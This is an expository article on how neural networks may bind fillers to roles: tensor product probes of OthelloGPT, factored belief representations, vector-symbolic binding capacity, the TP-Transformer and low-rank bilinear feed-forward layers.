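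Zhang and McCoy used *activation patching* to test whether the model itself uses this structure, which the preceding evidence does not show. This method copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Each prompt stated who would see whom and then began the same sentence in the passive, so that the model had to supply the original subject. Copying the right vector from a prompt about a linguist into one about an actor makes the model answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy then replaced one of the two runs with a calculation, taking a vector from a single run and adjusting it by the difference that a 128 × 4 encoder predicted for the change of subject. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of the calculated and copied vectors had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in each of three language models.

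So the model's behavior follows the part of the vector that the encoder describes. The near-perfect correlation is less impressive than it looks, though, because the encoder supplied only the difference between the two prompts and everything else came from a real run. A separate vector for each noun-as-subject would have produced the same difference. In a more specific edit, McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer.

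Another objection is that the researchers chose the roles. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the experiment cannot show whether the model has a role for subjects or one for second words. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a rich role scheme can always imitate a simpler one. If a network only records positions counted from the left, an encoder that uses the distance from both ends will still fit it perfectly. An earlier version of their method learned its own roles, but they preferred to specify them so they could study how a network encodes a structure they already understood. They also don't claim that a network multiplies fillers by roles. Their formula describes the resulting vectors, whatever computation produced them.

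### An Othello board with 64 roles

Three roles are not a demanding test of a small tensor product. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a case with 64 roles in OthelloGPT, a transformer of width 512 that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network is given only the moves, not the board. Earlier work had nevertheless shown that a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, can tell whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. With 64 squares and three possible contents for each, this takes 192 separate directions.

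Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and the contents as fillers. Their probe uses a learned linear map to turn the 512-wide vector $h$ into a small matrix $B$, and then scores content $c$ on square $s$ as

$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

With 52-wide roles and 2-wide fillers, $B$ has 104 entries. The probe identified the contents of the squares with 99% accuracy, the same as with the 192 separate directions. Two filler dimensions are enough for three contents because the choice depends only on the differences between three scores, and only two of those differences are independent. But the 64 role vectors cannot be linearly independent in 52 dimensions, so exact unbinding of arbitrary fillers is impossible. The probe can still be accurate despite the resulting cross-talk because it only has to pick the highest-scoring of three options.

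Lee and colleagues used a truncated singular value decomposition to test whether the 192 directions simply form a low-rank matrix, which any compression method could shrink. At rank 80, the decomposition had about as many parameters as their probe but was only 85% accurate. It reached 99% only at rank 120, with 50% more parameters.

The product probe saves parameters when turning what it reads into scores. Each rank-1 piece of the truncated matrix needs 512 numbers to read from the network and 192 more to turn the result into scores, so 80 pieces take 56,320 numbers. The product probe has 56,582, but it uses 53,248 of them to read from the network. It needs only 3,334 for the scores, since every square uses the same three filler vectors and every content uses the same 64 role vectors. This lets it read 104 directions instead of 80. The comparison somewhat favors the product, because Lee and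 colleagues trained that probe at its final size but made the other by truncating a finished one. Truncation minimizes the error in the probe's weights rather than its wrong answers, so a rank-80 probe trained from the start might have scored above 85%.

The 99% accuracy is also weak evidence about how OthelloGPT organizes its representation of the board. Lee and colleagues made synthetic vectors by assigning a random vector to each of the 192 combinations of square and content, then adding the 64 that applied to a given board position. These vectors satisfy additivity but have no sharing, and a product probe trained on them also reached 99%.

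The difference appeared in the probes' role vectors. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbors in role-vector space were also its neighbors on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their role vectors were, compared with 24% for the synthetic vectors and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random contents. Some of the pattern therefore comes from the probe and from which positions are common in Othello, but more than half seems to come from the network.

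This result depends on keeping the product small. With 64 role dimensions, each square can have its own dimension, and the probe is just the linear probes in another form. Lee and colleagues confirmed that its directions then matched the linear ones almost perfectly. In a version with separate row and column vectors of eight dimensions each, the learned vectors were nearly one-hot up to a rotation. Even a small product has no unique solution, because a change to the linear map can cancel a change to the role vectors.

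Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit the board. To change a piece on square $s$, they calculated the difference between the old and new bindings,

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$$

translated it back into the network's 512 dimensions, and added it at every layer. OthelloGPT's predicted moves then matched the rules for the edited board with almost no errors, even after several edits at once. But they searched for the best strength of each edit on every test position, and edits along the ordinary linear directions worked about as well. The test confirms that the network uses the information to choose moves, without favoring the tensor product over 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and contents.

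### Correlations that a small product loses

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose a small product and fitted it to a network. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) instead began by calculating how many dimensions a network would use to store a large product and how many to store a small one. They then trained transformers and counted the dimensions they used.

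Their question concerned uncertain information. Suppose a network tracks two hidden switches and believes that the first is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. If the switches are independent, the probabilities of the four joint states are the tensor product of the two beliefs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.56 \\ 0.06 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

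The network can store the whole table, which Shai and colleagues call the joint representation, or just 0.8 and 0.3 in separate directions, which they call the factored representation. Both are tensor products. In the joint form, the network binds the switches' contents to one another. The factored form is much smaller, because each switch is a role with its own block of dimensions.

If the switches are independent, the factored form loses nothing, because the two numbers determine the table. Now suppose the switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability. Each is on with probability 0.5, so the factored form stores 0.5 and 0.5, as it would if they were independent. If the first switch then turns out to be on, the joint form implies that the second is on too, while the factored form still gives it a probability of 0.5.

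The same loss affects sums of role-filler pairs. If a network represents uncertainty between "Ann loves Bob" and "Carol loves Dan" by averaging their two representations, the result is half Ann and half Carol as subject, and half Bob and half Dan as object. The average of "Ann loves Dan" and "Carol loves Bob" is the same. To preserve which subject goes with which object, the network would have to bind them to each other, which requires a larger product.

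Shai and colleagues generated text from five hidden processes running side by side. The state of each process is described by three numbers, one of which is fixed by the other two. The joint representation therefore needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and the factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The tokens were arbitrary numbers, so nothing in the data showed that they had five parts.

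After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's vectors. By the same measure, the joint representation would have needed 135. The main network was only 120 wide, too narrow to hold it, but networks up to 480 wide gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes overlapped only slightly, since their individual dimensions added up to 14 and all five together took up 12.

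In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behavior depended on the outputs of those before it. The network again settled at about 10 dimensions, so the processes didn't have to be independent. Shai and colleagues prove that the factored form loses no information as long as the processes start out uncorrelated and each new token lets the network update its belief about each process separately. The chain met this second condition because every token revealed all five outputs.

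To break the condition, they replaced some tokens at random. A replaced token is misleading about all five processes. If a token looks implausible for one process, it is probably noise, and the network should also discount what it suggests about the other four. This makes the correct beliefs about the five processes correlated, which the factored form cannot represent.

At every noise level, from 0.1% to 50% of tokens replaced, the networks' representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to ten. With 10% or more, they gradually gained dimensions later in training as the networks' predictions improved. Even at 50% noise, the final distribution of variation across dimensions was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

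Shai and colleagues interpret the early stage as a built-in preference for factoring, since the networks passed through it even when it made their predictions worse than necessary. A simpler possible explanation is that separate beliefs about the processes may account for most of what is predictable, so the networks would learn them first even without such a preference. The 95% threshold also leaves some doubt about the final stage, because a network could store correlations in directions that vary very little. The networks were small, with at most four layers, and were trained on synthetic data, so the experiments don't establish how often large language models use the extra dimensions that correlations require.

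## Compressing a tensor product into a vector of fixed width

The small tensor products in the previous section save space by using narrow fillers and roles. Vector-symbolic architectures instead keep the vectors wide and compress their product, which Pence and colleagues describe as giving up exactness for a fixed memory size. For a flat list of roles, the compressed vector takes about as much space as a small tensor product. The main advantage of compression is that the width can stay the same when structures are nested.

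### Choosing which products to keep

The binding operations below are bilinear, so their results on pairs of one-hot vectors determine everything else. Write $e_i$ for the one-hot vector with its 1 in position $i$. For any bilinear binding $B$,

$$B(f, r) = \sum_{i,j} f_i r_j \, B(e_i, e_j) = P\,\text{vec}(f r^\top)$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix with $d$ rows and $d^2$ columns. Each entry of the bound vector is therefore a weighted sum of entries of the outer product, and the binding operations differ only in the weights. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, make the same point about vector-symbolic architectures in general.

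At width 4,096, $P$ discards at least 16,773,120 of the product's 16,777,216 dimensions. Binding can still work because a stored structure is the sum of only a few outer products, and a good $P$ maps most such sums to different vectors. A dense $P$ would be as impractical as the dense map in the cost calculation, but the more efficient operations follow such regular patterns that a network never has to store $P$.

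The *elementwise product* (entry-by-entry multiplication) keeps only the diagonal. Take Ann's toy vector, (1, 0, 2), and the role (1, −1, −1). Their outer product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\2&-2&-2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its diagonal is (1, 0, −2). Multiplying by the role again gives back (1, 0, 2), because each entry of the role is 1 or −1 and so has a square of 1. Other roles can destroy information. The subject role from the earlier example, (1, 0, 0), would keep Ann's first entry and erase the other two.

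Circular convolution uses all nine products. It adds them up in three groups, which the letters mark here:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a&b&c\\b&c&a\\c&a&b \end{pmatrix}$$

Each group is a diagonal that runs from upper right to lower left and wraps around at the edge. For Ann and her role, the sums are $a = 1 + 0 - 2 = -1$, $b = -1 + 0 - 2 = -3$ and $c = -1 + 0 + 2 = 1$, so the bound vector is (−1, −3, 1). Plate proposed this operation in the early 1990s because ordinary convolution, which doesn't wrap around, returns a longer vector each time.

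Circular correlation is the usual way to unbind a circular convolution, but it recovers the filler only approximately, even for a single pair. In the example it returns (1, −3, 5) rather than (3, 0, 6), which is three times the vector for Ann. The error matters less with wide random vectors, because the result is still much closer to the right filler than to any other.

Circular convolution is the same as taking the Fourier transform of both vectors, multiplying the results entry by entry and transforming back. Like the entrywise product, it therefore keeps the diagonal of the tensor product, but in Fourier coordinates.

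Random sketches mix the products less predictably. *Count sketch* assigns each entry of a vector to one of $d$ outputs at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up the entries at each output. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (2015) applies this to the filler and role separately, then convolves the results. This gives a count sketch of the entire outer product without forming that product. Dot products between sketches are correct on average. According to *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling* (2016), each output contains an average of $n_x n_y / d$ products for inputs of widths $n_x$ and $n_y$. When all three widths are 4,096, the average is 4,096 products per output, the same number as in circular convolution.

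### A matrix for each role

For a fixed role, any bilinear binding multiplies the filler by a matrix, like $A_r$ in the previous section. With the elementwise product, this matrix has the role's entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With circular convolution, each row is the row above shifted by one place. A network could also learn a separate, unrestricted matrix for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe this method, which represents the ordered pair $(x, y)$ as

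$$Ax + By$$

If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, then $Ax$ and $By$ are nearly orthogonal even when $x$ and $y$ are the same word. The network checks whether a feature $v$ is in the first slot by taking the dot product of $Ax + By$ with $Av$. The two slots share the same dimensions, so they are in superposition. Each unrestricted matrix has 16.8 million weights at width 4,096, so this method is practical only for a modest number of roles.

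Attention heads do something similar. If one head copies information from the subject to the full stop and another copies it from the object, each multiplies what it copies by its own value and output matrices, so the sum at the full stop has the form $Ax + By$. But Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the analogy is inexact. A head's matrix has low rank, training does not guarantee that different heads' matrices are nearly orthogonal, and the network also applies nonlinear steps. With low-rank matrices, a slot can reliably hold only those features whose length the matrix roughly preserves.

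Role matrices would also make it harder to find features inside a network. The same feature would appear as $Av$ in one slot and $Bv$ in another, and a method that looks for individual directions would list the two as unrelated. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. Compressed outer products could make the problem worse, because $m$ features can form up to $m^2$ bound pairs, each with its own direction.

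### Cross-talk among superposed pairs

The number of pairs one vector can hold is easiest to derive for the elementwise product. Suppose a network superposes $k$ pairs in a vector of width $d$, and every entry of every filler and role is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network has the exact role and a list of $N$ candidate fillers, and it picks the candidate with the highest dot product.

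The stored vector is $s = \sum_i f_i \circ r_i$, where ∘ now stands for the elementwise product. Unbinding the first role gives

$$s \circ r_1 = f_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} f_i \circ r_i \circ r_1$$

The first term is the right filler and the rest is cross-talk. The right filler has dot product $d$ with itself. Each of the other $k-1$ terms adds a sum of $d$ random signs, with mean 0 and variance $d$. The right filler's score therefore has mean $d$ and variance $(k-1)d$, while a wrong candidate's has mean 0 and variance $kd$.

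The difference between the two scores is the margin over that candidate. It has an average of $d$ and a variance of about $2kd$. Sums of many random signs are approximately normally distributed, so the probability that the wrong candidate wins is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d/4k}$. With $N-1$ wrong candidates, the total probability of error is at most $N-1$ times as large. Setting that equal to an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$ gives

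$$d = 4k \ln \frac{N-1}{2\varepsilon}$$

The width grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 15 pairs, 1,000 candidates and a 1% error rate, the width is 60 × ln(49,950), or about 649. A vocabulary of 128,000 raises the width to about 940. A vector of width 4,096 could hold about 65 pairs with fillers from that vocabulary if it held nothing else.

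Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, derive the same formula and show that it overestimates the width. Their tighter approximation gives a width of 542 for the first example, and evaluating their exact integral numerically gives about 490. Their theory also matched simulations with circular convolution and random orthogonal matrices, so the choice of binding operation makes little difference when the vectors are random.

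*A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) provides an independent check by measuring the width needed to recover 99% of the vectors in 15 superposed pairs from a list of 1,000 candidates. It also measures the width needed for 15 superposed vectors without binding.

| Binding operation | Computing steps, order of | Width for 15 single vectors | Width for 15 pairs |
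|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise product, entries 1 or −1 | $d$ | 470 | 490 |
| The same, with sums rounded to 1 or −1 | $d$ | 790 | 780 |
| Elementwise product, complex entries | $d$ | 330 | 340 |
| Circular convolution | $d \log d$ | 510 | 520 |
| Orthogonal role matrices | $d^2$ | 510 | 570 |

The 490 for the elementwise product agrees with the theory, though the match is this close partly by luck, because Schlegel and colleagues tested only widths that are square numbers, such as 484 and 529. The complex version needs fewer entries, but each is a complex number, which takes two real numbers to write in full. In most rows, pairs need hardly more width than single vectors. Nearly all the width is therefore needed for superposition, and any method with a shared vector has this requirement unless it gives the items separate dimensions.

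Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, searched for the best bilinear binding. An operation based on octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers, allowed more accurate unbinding than earlier methods when a vector held few pairs, but random weights did just as well when it held many.

Theorems confirm the scaling but don't give exact widths. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, treat the operations as random sketches and prove that a width of order $k \log(N/\delta)$ is enough to test every possible pair correctly, with failure probability at most $\delta$. This theorem covers the version with rounded sums and requires roles and fillers to come from separate sets and each role to occur only once. If any two symbols can be bound,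 the products are no longer independent. For example, multiplying $a \circ b$ by $b \circ c$ gives $a \circ c$. The paper's bound for this more general case is for unrounded sums and contains the cube of a logarithm.

These codes store information inefficiently. Each entry of a language model's vectors typically takes up 16 bits, but Frady and colleagues calculate that these codes store at most about 0.4 bits per entry for an alphabet of 27 symbols and just over 0.5 for large alphabets. Plate had earlier established that the maximum is at least 0.16. The maximum occurs at a fairly high error rate, so capacity is lower when retrieval must be reliable. The 65 pairs above amount to about 0.27 bits per entry.

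The assumption that the vectors are random is the least realistic one for a trained network. *Sutra* (2026), which describes a system for running vector-symbolic programs on existing embeddings, reports that the elementwise product fails on these embeddings because multiplying correlated vectors produces too much cross-talk. The system instead gives each role a random orthogonal matrix, so that the contributions of the other role-filler pairs point in random directions even if the fillers are similar.

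Similar candidates are still hard to tell apart. Suppose the right filler and a wrong one have a dot product of 0.9 after scaling both to length 1. The average margin between them is a tenth as large as it would be if they were orthogonal, but the noise in it shrinks only by a factor of about 3, so keeping the same error rate takes ten times the width.

### Comparison with a small tensor product

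A full tensor product at width 4,096 needs 16.8 million numbers, but comparing that with 490 or 940 overstates the reduction because the goals differ. The full product is sized to recover arbitrary 4,096-wide vectors, whereas the smaller figures are for picking an item from a list, which a small tensor product can also do.

If each of the $k$ roles has its own dimension, unbinding is exact and the fillers only need to differ from one another. Seventeen entries, each 1 or −1, give 131,072 distinct codes, enough for a vocabulary of 128,000. Fifteen roles then take 15 × 17 = 255 numbers, compared with about 940 for the compressed version. For 1,000 candidates, ten entries per filler are enough, so fifteen roles take 150 numbers, compared with 490.

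These codes are as short as possible, so the codes for two fillers may differ in a single entry, and a little noise from elsewhere in the network could turn one into the other. Longer codes with random entries would tolerate more noise, and their length would still grow only with $\log N$. Both methods therefore need on the order of $k \log N$ numbers. The $d^2$ comes from binding two wide vectors, and keeping track of which filler goes with which role does not generally require that many numbers.

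Compression helps when a structure uses only a few of many possible roles. A tensor product with independent roles needs a dimension for every role that might occur, while a compressed vector's width depends mainly on the number of pairs it actually holds. This difference matters most for nested structures. A binary tree with 12 levels has 4,095 possible positions, so with a dimension for each position and 17-entry fillers, the tensor product takes 69,615 numbers. If only 15 positions are occupied, the compressed version still takes about 940.

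Compressed sensing explains why so much compression can be harmless. Recovering a vector of $M$ entries, only $K$ of them nonzero, takes on the order of $K \log(M/K)$ random weighted sums of those entries. Frady and colleagues (2020) show that the elementwise product of two dense random codes consists of such sums over the entries of the tensor product of the underlying sparse vectors. In their simulations, a width of about 40 was enough to recover the individual sparse vectors, but recovering their tensor product took more than 140. The recovery method decodes all the entries together and has much less cross-talk than decoding with simple dot products, but it fails abruptly when the width is too small.

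Constant width also makes recursion simple. In "Carol knows that Ann loves Bob", Ann's contribution is Ann ∘ subject ∘ object, which still has only 4,096 entries. But the elementwise product and circular convolution don't depend on order. Ann ∘ subject ∘ object is the same vector as Ann ∘ object ∘ subject, so the subject of an object clause gets the same code as the object of a subject clause. With entries of 1 and −1, using the elementwise product to bind a filler to the same role twice also returns the original filler.

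Role matrices avoid both problems. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are random matrices for the left and right branches of a tree, $M_1 M_2$ generally differs from $M_2 M_1$, so each position gets its own code. Shuffling a vector's entries before binding also makes order matter, and it takes less computation.

Each occupied position adds cross-talk wherever it is in the tree, and approximate unbinding adds more error at each level unless a clean-up step removes it. Rounding is especially harmful. Clarkson and colleagues analyze a case where random vectors are added one at a time and each sum is rounded to entries of 1 or −1. After ten vectors, an entry matches the first vector with a probability of only 50.1%, barely better than chance. Even without rounding, the width their theorem guarantees is sufficient grows steeply with the number of symbols in each binding.

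### Elementwise binding in the TP-Transformer

A standard attention head never multiplies the information it retrieves by a role vector. In 2019, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, added this step to a small transformer, which they called the TP-Transformer. Besides a query, a key and a value, each head computes a role vector $r$ from the position that is doing the attending. The head collects values as usual into a weighted sum $\bar v$, and then writes

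$$W_O(\bar v \circ r)$$

to the residual stream, leaving out constant terms. The retrieved information is the filler, and $r$ represents its relation to the attending position. Adding up the outputs of all the heads gives a compressed version of a tensor product representation.

Schlag and colleagues motivate the design with the expression $(a/b)/(c/d)$. Suppose a network has only one attention head per layer and nothing else. In the first layer, the position of $a$ retrieves $b$ and the position of $c$ retrieves $d$. In the second, another position attends equally to $a$ and $c$. If $M$ is the first head's combined value and output matrix, the information it retrieves is proportional to

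$$a + c + Mb + Md$$

before the second head applies its own matrices. The expression $(a/d)/(c/b)$ gives the same sum, so that position cannot tell the two apart. In the TP-Transformer, the role computed at $a$ multiplies the value from $b$, and the role computed at $c$ multiplies the value from $d$, which makes the sums different. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary transformer could also separate them by using other heads or the nonlinear layers in between.

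The model was 512 wide, with eight heads of width 64 and six layers each in its encoder and decoder. A full tensor product would have had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries per head. Mapping these back to the residual stream would have taken 2.1 million weights per head and 16.8 million per attention layer, a third as many as the whole model had. Schlag and colleagues considered the full product too demanding to train, and narrower vectors proved too small for the task.

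The model was trained on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains 56 types of problem in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other areas. The model reads each question as a string of characters and must produce the exact answer. Some test problems resemble the training data (interpolation), while others go beyond its range (extrapolation).

| Model | Weights | Training steps | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
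|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published transformer | 30 million | 500,000 | 76.00% | 50.00% |
| Schlag and colleagues' transformer | 44.2 million | 700,000 | 77.42% | 52.00% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.2 million | 700,000 | 80.67% | 52.48% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.2 million | 1,700,000 | 84.24% | 55.40% |

The TP-Transformer's final score was a record at the time, 8.24 percentage points above the earlier transformer, but that gain also reflects a larger model and more than three times as many training steps. Compared with the paper's own transformer after the same number of steps, it scored 3.25 points higher on interpolation and about half a point higher on extrapolation, though it still had 11% more weights.

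It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from binding. Multiplying by $r$ makes a head's output depend on products of its inputs, which could help even if $r$ did not represent a role. There is some evidence that $r$ did represent a role. When Schlag and colleagues grouped the role vectors of one randomly chosen head, digits in numerators and denominators fell into separate groups. In fractions of fractions, digits in the denominator of a denominator were correctly grouped with numerators. Schlag and colleagues identified these groups by hand from a sample of 128 problems and did not test whether changing a role vector changed the answer.

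The elementwise product keeps only the 64 diagonal products in each head and discards the other 4,032, which might be more useful. Schlag and colleagues argue that training can adjust the learned matrices that compute the value and role so that the 64 most useful combinations end up on the diagonal. Their argument assumes that each of these combinations multiplies one direction of the value by one direction of the role, and that no two share a direction. When that holds, the elementwise product can match the best 64-dimensional compression of the full tensor product.

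## Low-rank bilinear layers

Most current language models do something similar to the TP-Transformer in their feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons), which multiply two projections of the residual stream entry by entry and map the result back to the stream. With enough multiplications, these steps can compute any bilinear map of two vectors, but the number that is practical in a model limits them to maps of low rank.

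### Three matrices in place of a cube

A bilinear map from two vectors $x$ and $y$ to a third vector $z$ has the form

$$z_i = \sum_{j,k} B_{ijk}\, x_j y_k$$

The weights $B_{ijk}$ form a *three-way tensor*, a cube of numbers with $d$ entries along each side. This tensor is the matrix $P$ from the previous section with each row of $d^2$ weights arranged in a $d \times d$ square, so at width 4,096 it also has 68.7 billion weights.

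The factored form replaces the cube with three matrices:

$$z = D\,(Lx \circ Ry)$$

$L$ and $R$ are $r \times d$ matrices, and $D$ is $d \times r$. The layer takes the dot product of each row of $L$ with $x$ and multiplies it by the dot product of the matching row of $R$ with $y$. $D$ then combines the $r$ products into $d$ outputs. The elementwise product is the special case where $r = d$ and all three matrices are the identity.

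This form has $3dr$ weights. With $r$ = 16,384, four times the model width, that is 201 million weights, 1/341 as many as in the full $d \times d \times d$ tensor.

To see what the saving costs, write out the cube that the three matrices produce:

$$B_{ijk} = \sum_{h=1}^{r} D_{ih} L_{hj} R_{hk}$$

Each term in the sum is a rank-1 tensor, meaning that every entry is a product of three numbers, one from each of three vectors. The *rank* of a three-way tensor is the smallest number of rank-1 terms that add up to it, so a factored layer can compute a map exactly only if $r$ is at least the rank of the map's tensor. Taylor describes this kind of sum, the CP decomposition, as the simplest extension of the singular value decomposition to tensors. Unlike the rank of a matrix, the rank of a tensor can be much larger than its width.

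### What too few products lose

Suppose $x$ is a filler, either Ann (1, 0) or Bob (0, 1), and $y$ is a role, either subject (1, 0) or object (0, 1). The full tensor product consists of $x_1y_1$, $x_1y_2$, $x_2y_1$ and $x_2y_2$, and each of the four is 1 for exactly one pair. A layer with $r$ = 4 can compute them all. With $r$ = 2 it has to choose, and these are two of its options:

| Pair | $x_1y_1$ and $x_2y_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)$ and $(x_1-x_2)(y_1-y_2)$ |
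|---|---|---|
| Ann as subject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ann as object | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Bob as subject | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Bob as object | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The middle column gives zero for both Ann as object and Bob as subject, so it also gives zero for "Bob loves Ann". The right-hand column uses all four products, but only in the combinations $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$ and $x_1y_2 + x_2y_1$. Adding the codes for the pairs in each sentence gives (2, 2) for "Ann loves Bob" and (2, −2) for "Bob loves Ann", which distinguishes the two sentences. But Ann as subject alone has the same code as Bob as object. Other choices of $L$ and $R$ would change which pairs share a code, but a layer with two products always loses at least two independent combinations of the original four.

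The layer needs $r = mn$ to keep every product of an $m$-wide filler and an $n$-wide role. The 16,384 products in the larger example are exactly enough for a 128-wide filler and a 128-wide role. The layer could form that full tensor product internally, but $D$ would have to compress it to the 4,096 entries of the residual stream.

The number of outputs doesn't determine the rank. The two outputs $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$ and $x_1y_2 + x_2y_1$ need only two products, the ones in the right-hand column. Changing one sign gives

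$$x_1y_1 - x_2y_2 \quad\text{and}\quad x_1y_2 + x_2y_1$$

which is the rule for multiplying complex numbers, and this map needs three. If two products were enough, some weighted combination of the outputs would cancel one of them and leave at most a single product, whose matrix of weights has rank at most 1. But the combination with weights $a$ and $b$ has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & -a \end{pmatrix}$$

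with determinant $-(a^2+b^2)$. This is zero only if both weights are zero, so the matrix always has rank 2. The products $x_1y_1$, $x_2y_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)$ are enough.

### The rank of an arbitrary map

A simple count shows how large $r$ has to be in general. A rank-1 term consists of three vectors of width $d$, but it has only $3d-2$ free numbers, because doubling one vector and halving another changes nothing. The cube has $d^3$ free numbers, so almost every map needs at least

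$$r = \frac{d^3}{3d-2}$$

products, or about 5.59 million at width 4,096.

Some bilinear maps have more than the typical rank, but *On Maximum, Typical and Generic Ranks* (Blekherman and Teitler, 2014) proves that none has more than twice the typical rank. For real tensors, the proof starts with a small ball of tensors that all have the same typical rank. The differences between tensors in this ball fill a region around zero, and any tensor can be scaled into that region without changing its rank. Every tensor therefore has the same rank as a difference of two tensors of typical rank, which is at most twice the typical rank. For three-way tensors, older work gave a tighter bound of $d(d+1)/2$, or 8.39 million.

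*The asymptotics of maximal rank of three-way tensors* (Buczyński and Michałek, November 2026) proves that the maximum is $d^2/3$ plus a term that grows as $d^{3/2}$. The proof also covers a region around zero, using a set of rank-1 terms that sum to zero and can be adjusted slightly to produce every nearby tensor. It then applies the same scaling step. At width 4,096, the paper's explicit bound is 5.84 million, so the hardest map needs at most about 4% more products than a typical one.

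The factored form therefore saves nothing on an arbitrary map, because with 5.59 million products its three matrices have slightly more weights than the cube. It saves weights only for maps with unusually low rank, and 16,384 products is about 1/341 of what a typical map needs.

A single output needs far fewer products, because its weights form a $d$-by-$d$ matrix, which the singular value decomposition breaks into at most 4,096 products. A layer with 16,384 products could therefore compute four unrestricted outputs, or give each of its 4,096 outputs four products of its own. Sharing products between outputs allows many arrangements between these two.

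In a transformer's feed-forward layer, both inputs are the same vector $x$. Since $x_jx_k$ equals $x_kx_j$, only the sum of the weights $B_{ijk}$ and $B_{ikj}$ matters. This roughly halves the number of independent weights, to 34.4 billion. By the same calculation, almost every map then requires at least 2.8 million products, which is still 171 times as many as 16,384.

### From bilinear pooling to gated layers

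An early use of the factored form was answering questions about images, where a network combines an image vector with a question vector. *Bilinear pooling* does this with the outer product. An earlier low-rank method gave every output its own pair of thin matrices, but together these matrices still formed two three-way tensors. *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling* shares one pair of projections among all the outputs and uses a third matrix to mix the products, which is the factored form above.

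On a standard test of visual question answering, the resulting system scored 65.1% with 51.9 million parameters, while a system that used random sketches of the outer product scored 64.2% with 69.2 million. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the gain does not come only from the learned projections. In an intermediate version of the system, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 64.5% when a nonlinear function was applied to the projections before multiplying them, which made the layer no longer purely bilinear.

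The feed-forward layers of many language models have a similar nonlinear step. In older transformers, these layers used a single input projection and set its negative entries to zero. A *gated* layer multiplies two projections of the same vector:

$$D\,(Lx \circ \sigma(Rx))$$

Here $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. In the common SwiGLU version, it turns a number $t$ into $t/(1+e^{-t})$, which is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive and close to zero when $t$ is large and negative. If the gate projection is 3 and the other projection is 2, the result is 5.7, close to the exact product of 6. If the gate is −3, the result is −0.28 instead of −6. A gated neuron is therefore roughly a multiplication that switches off when the gate is negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) notes that Llama and OLMo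 models use SwiGLU, while Gemma uses a close relative.

A *bilinear layer* leaves out $\sigma$, so the three-way tensor describes everything the layer does. This makes the layer much easier to analyze. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU in a model with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss (prediction error, where lower is better) was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The bilinear layers ran faster, so the gap nearly closed when both had the same training time, with losses of 1.337 and 1.336.

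Tests in January 2026 used larger models, with about 500 million parameters, and also replaced the attention mechanism. Models that consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions are called *tensor transformers*. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) describes the usual design, in which each head computes two sets of scores and multiplies them together instead of applying softmax. The January tests covered all four combinations of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference to how much web text the models needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more text than the standard model with SwiGLU and softmax, even though its extra query and key matrices gave it about 10% more parameters.

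These results are encouraging but rough. At the size of the smallest GPT-2, the tensor versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited softmax attention at that size. The experiments did not include a search for better settings at either size, and the comparison did not account for differences in speed per training step, although softmax attention had the better-optimized code.

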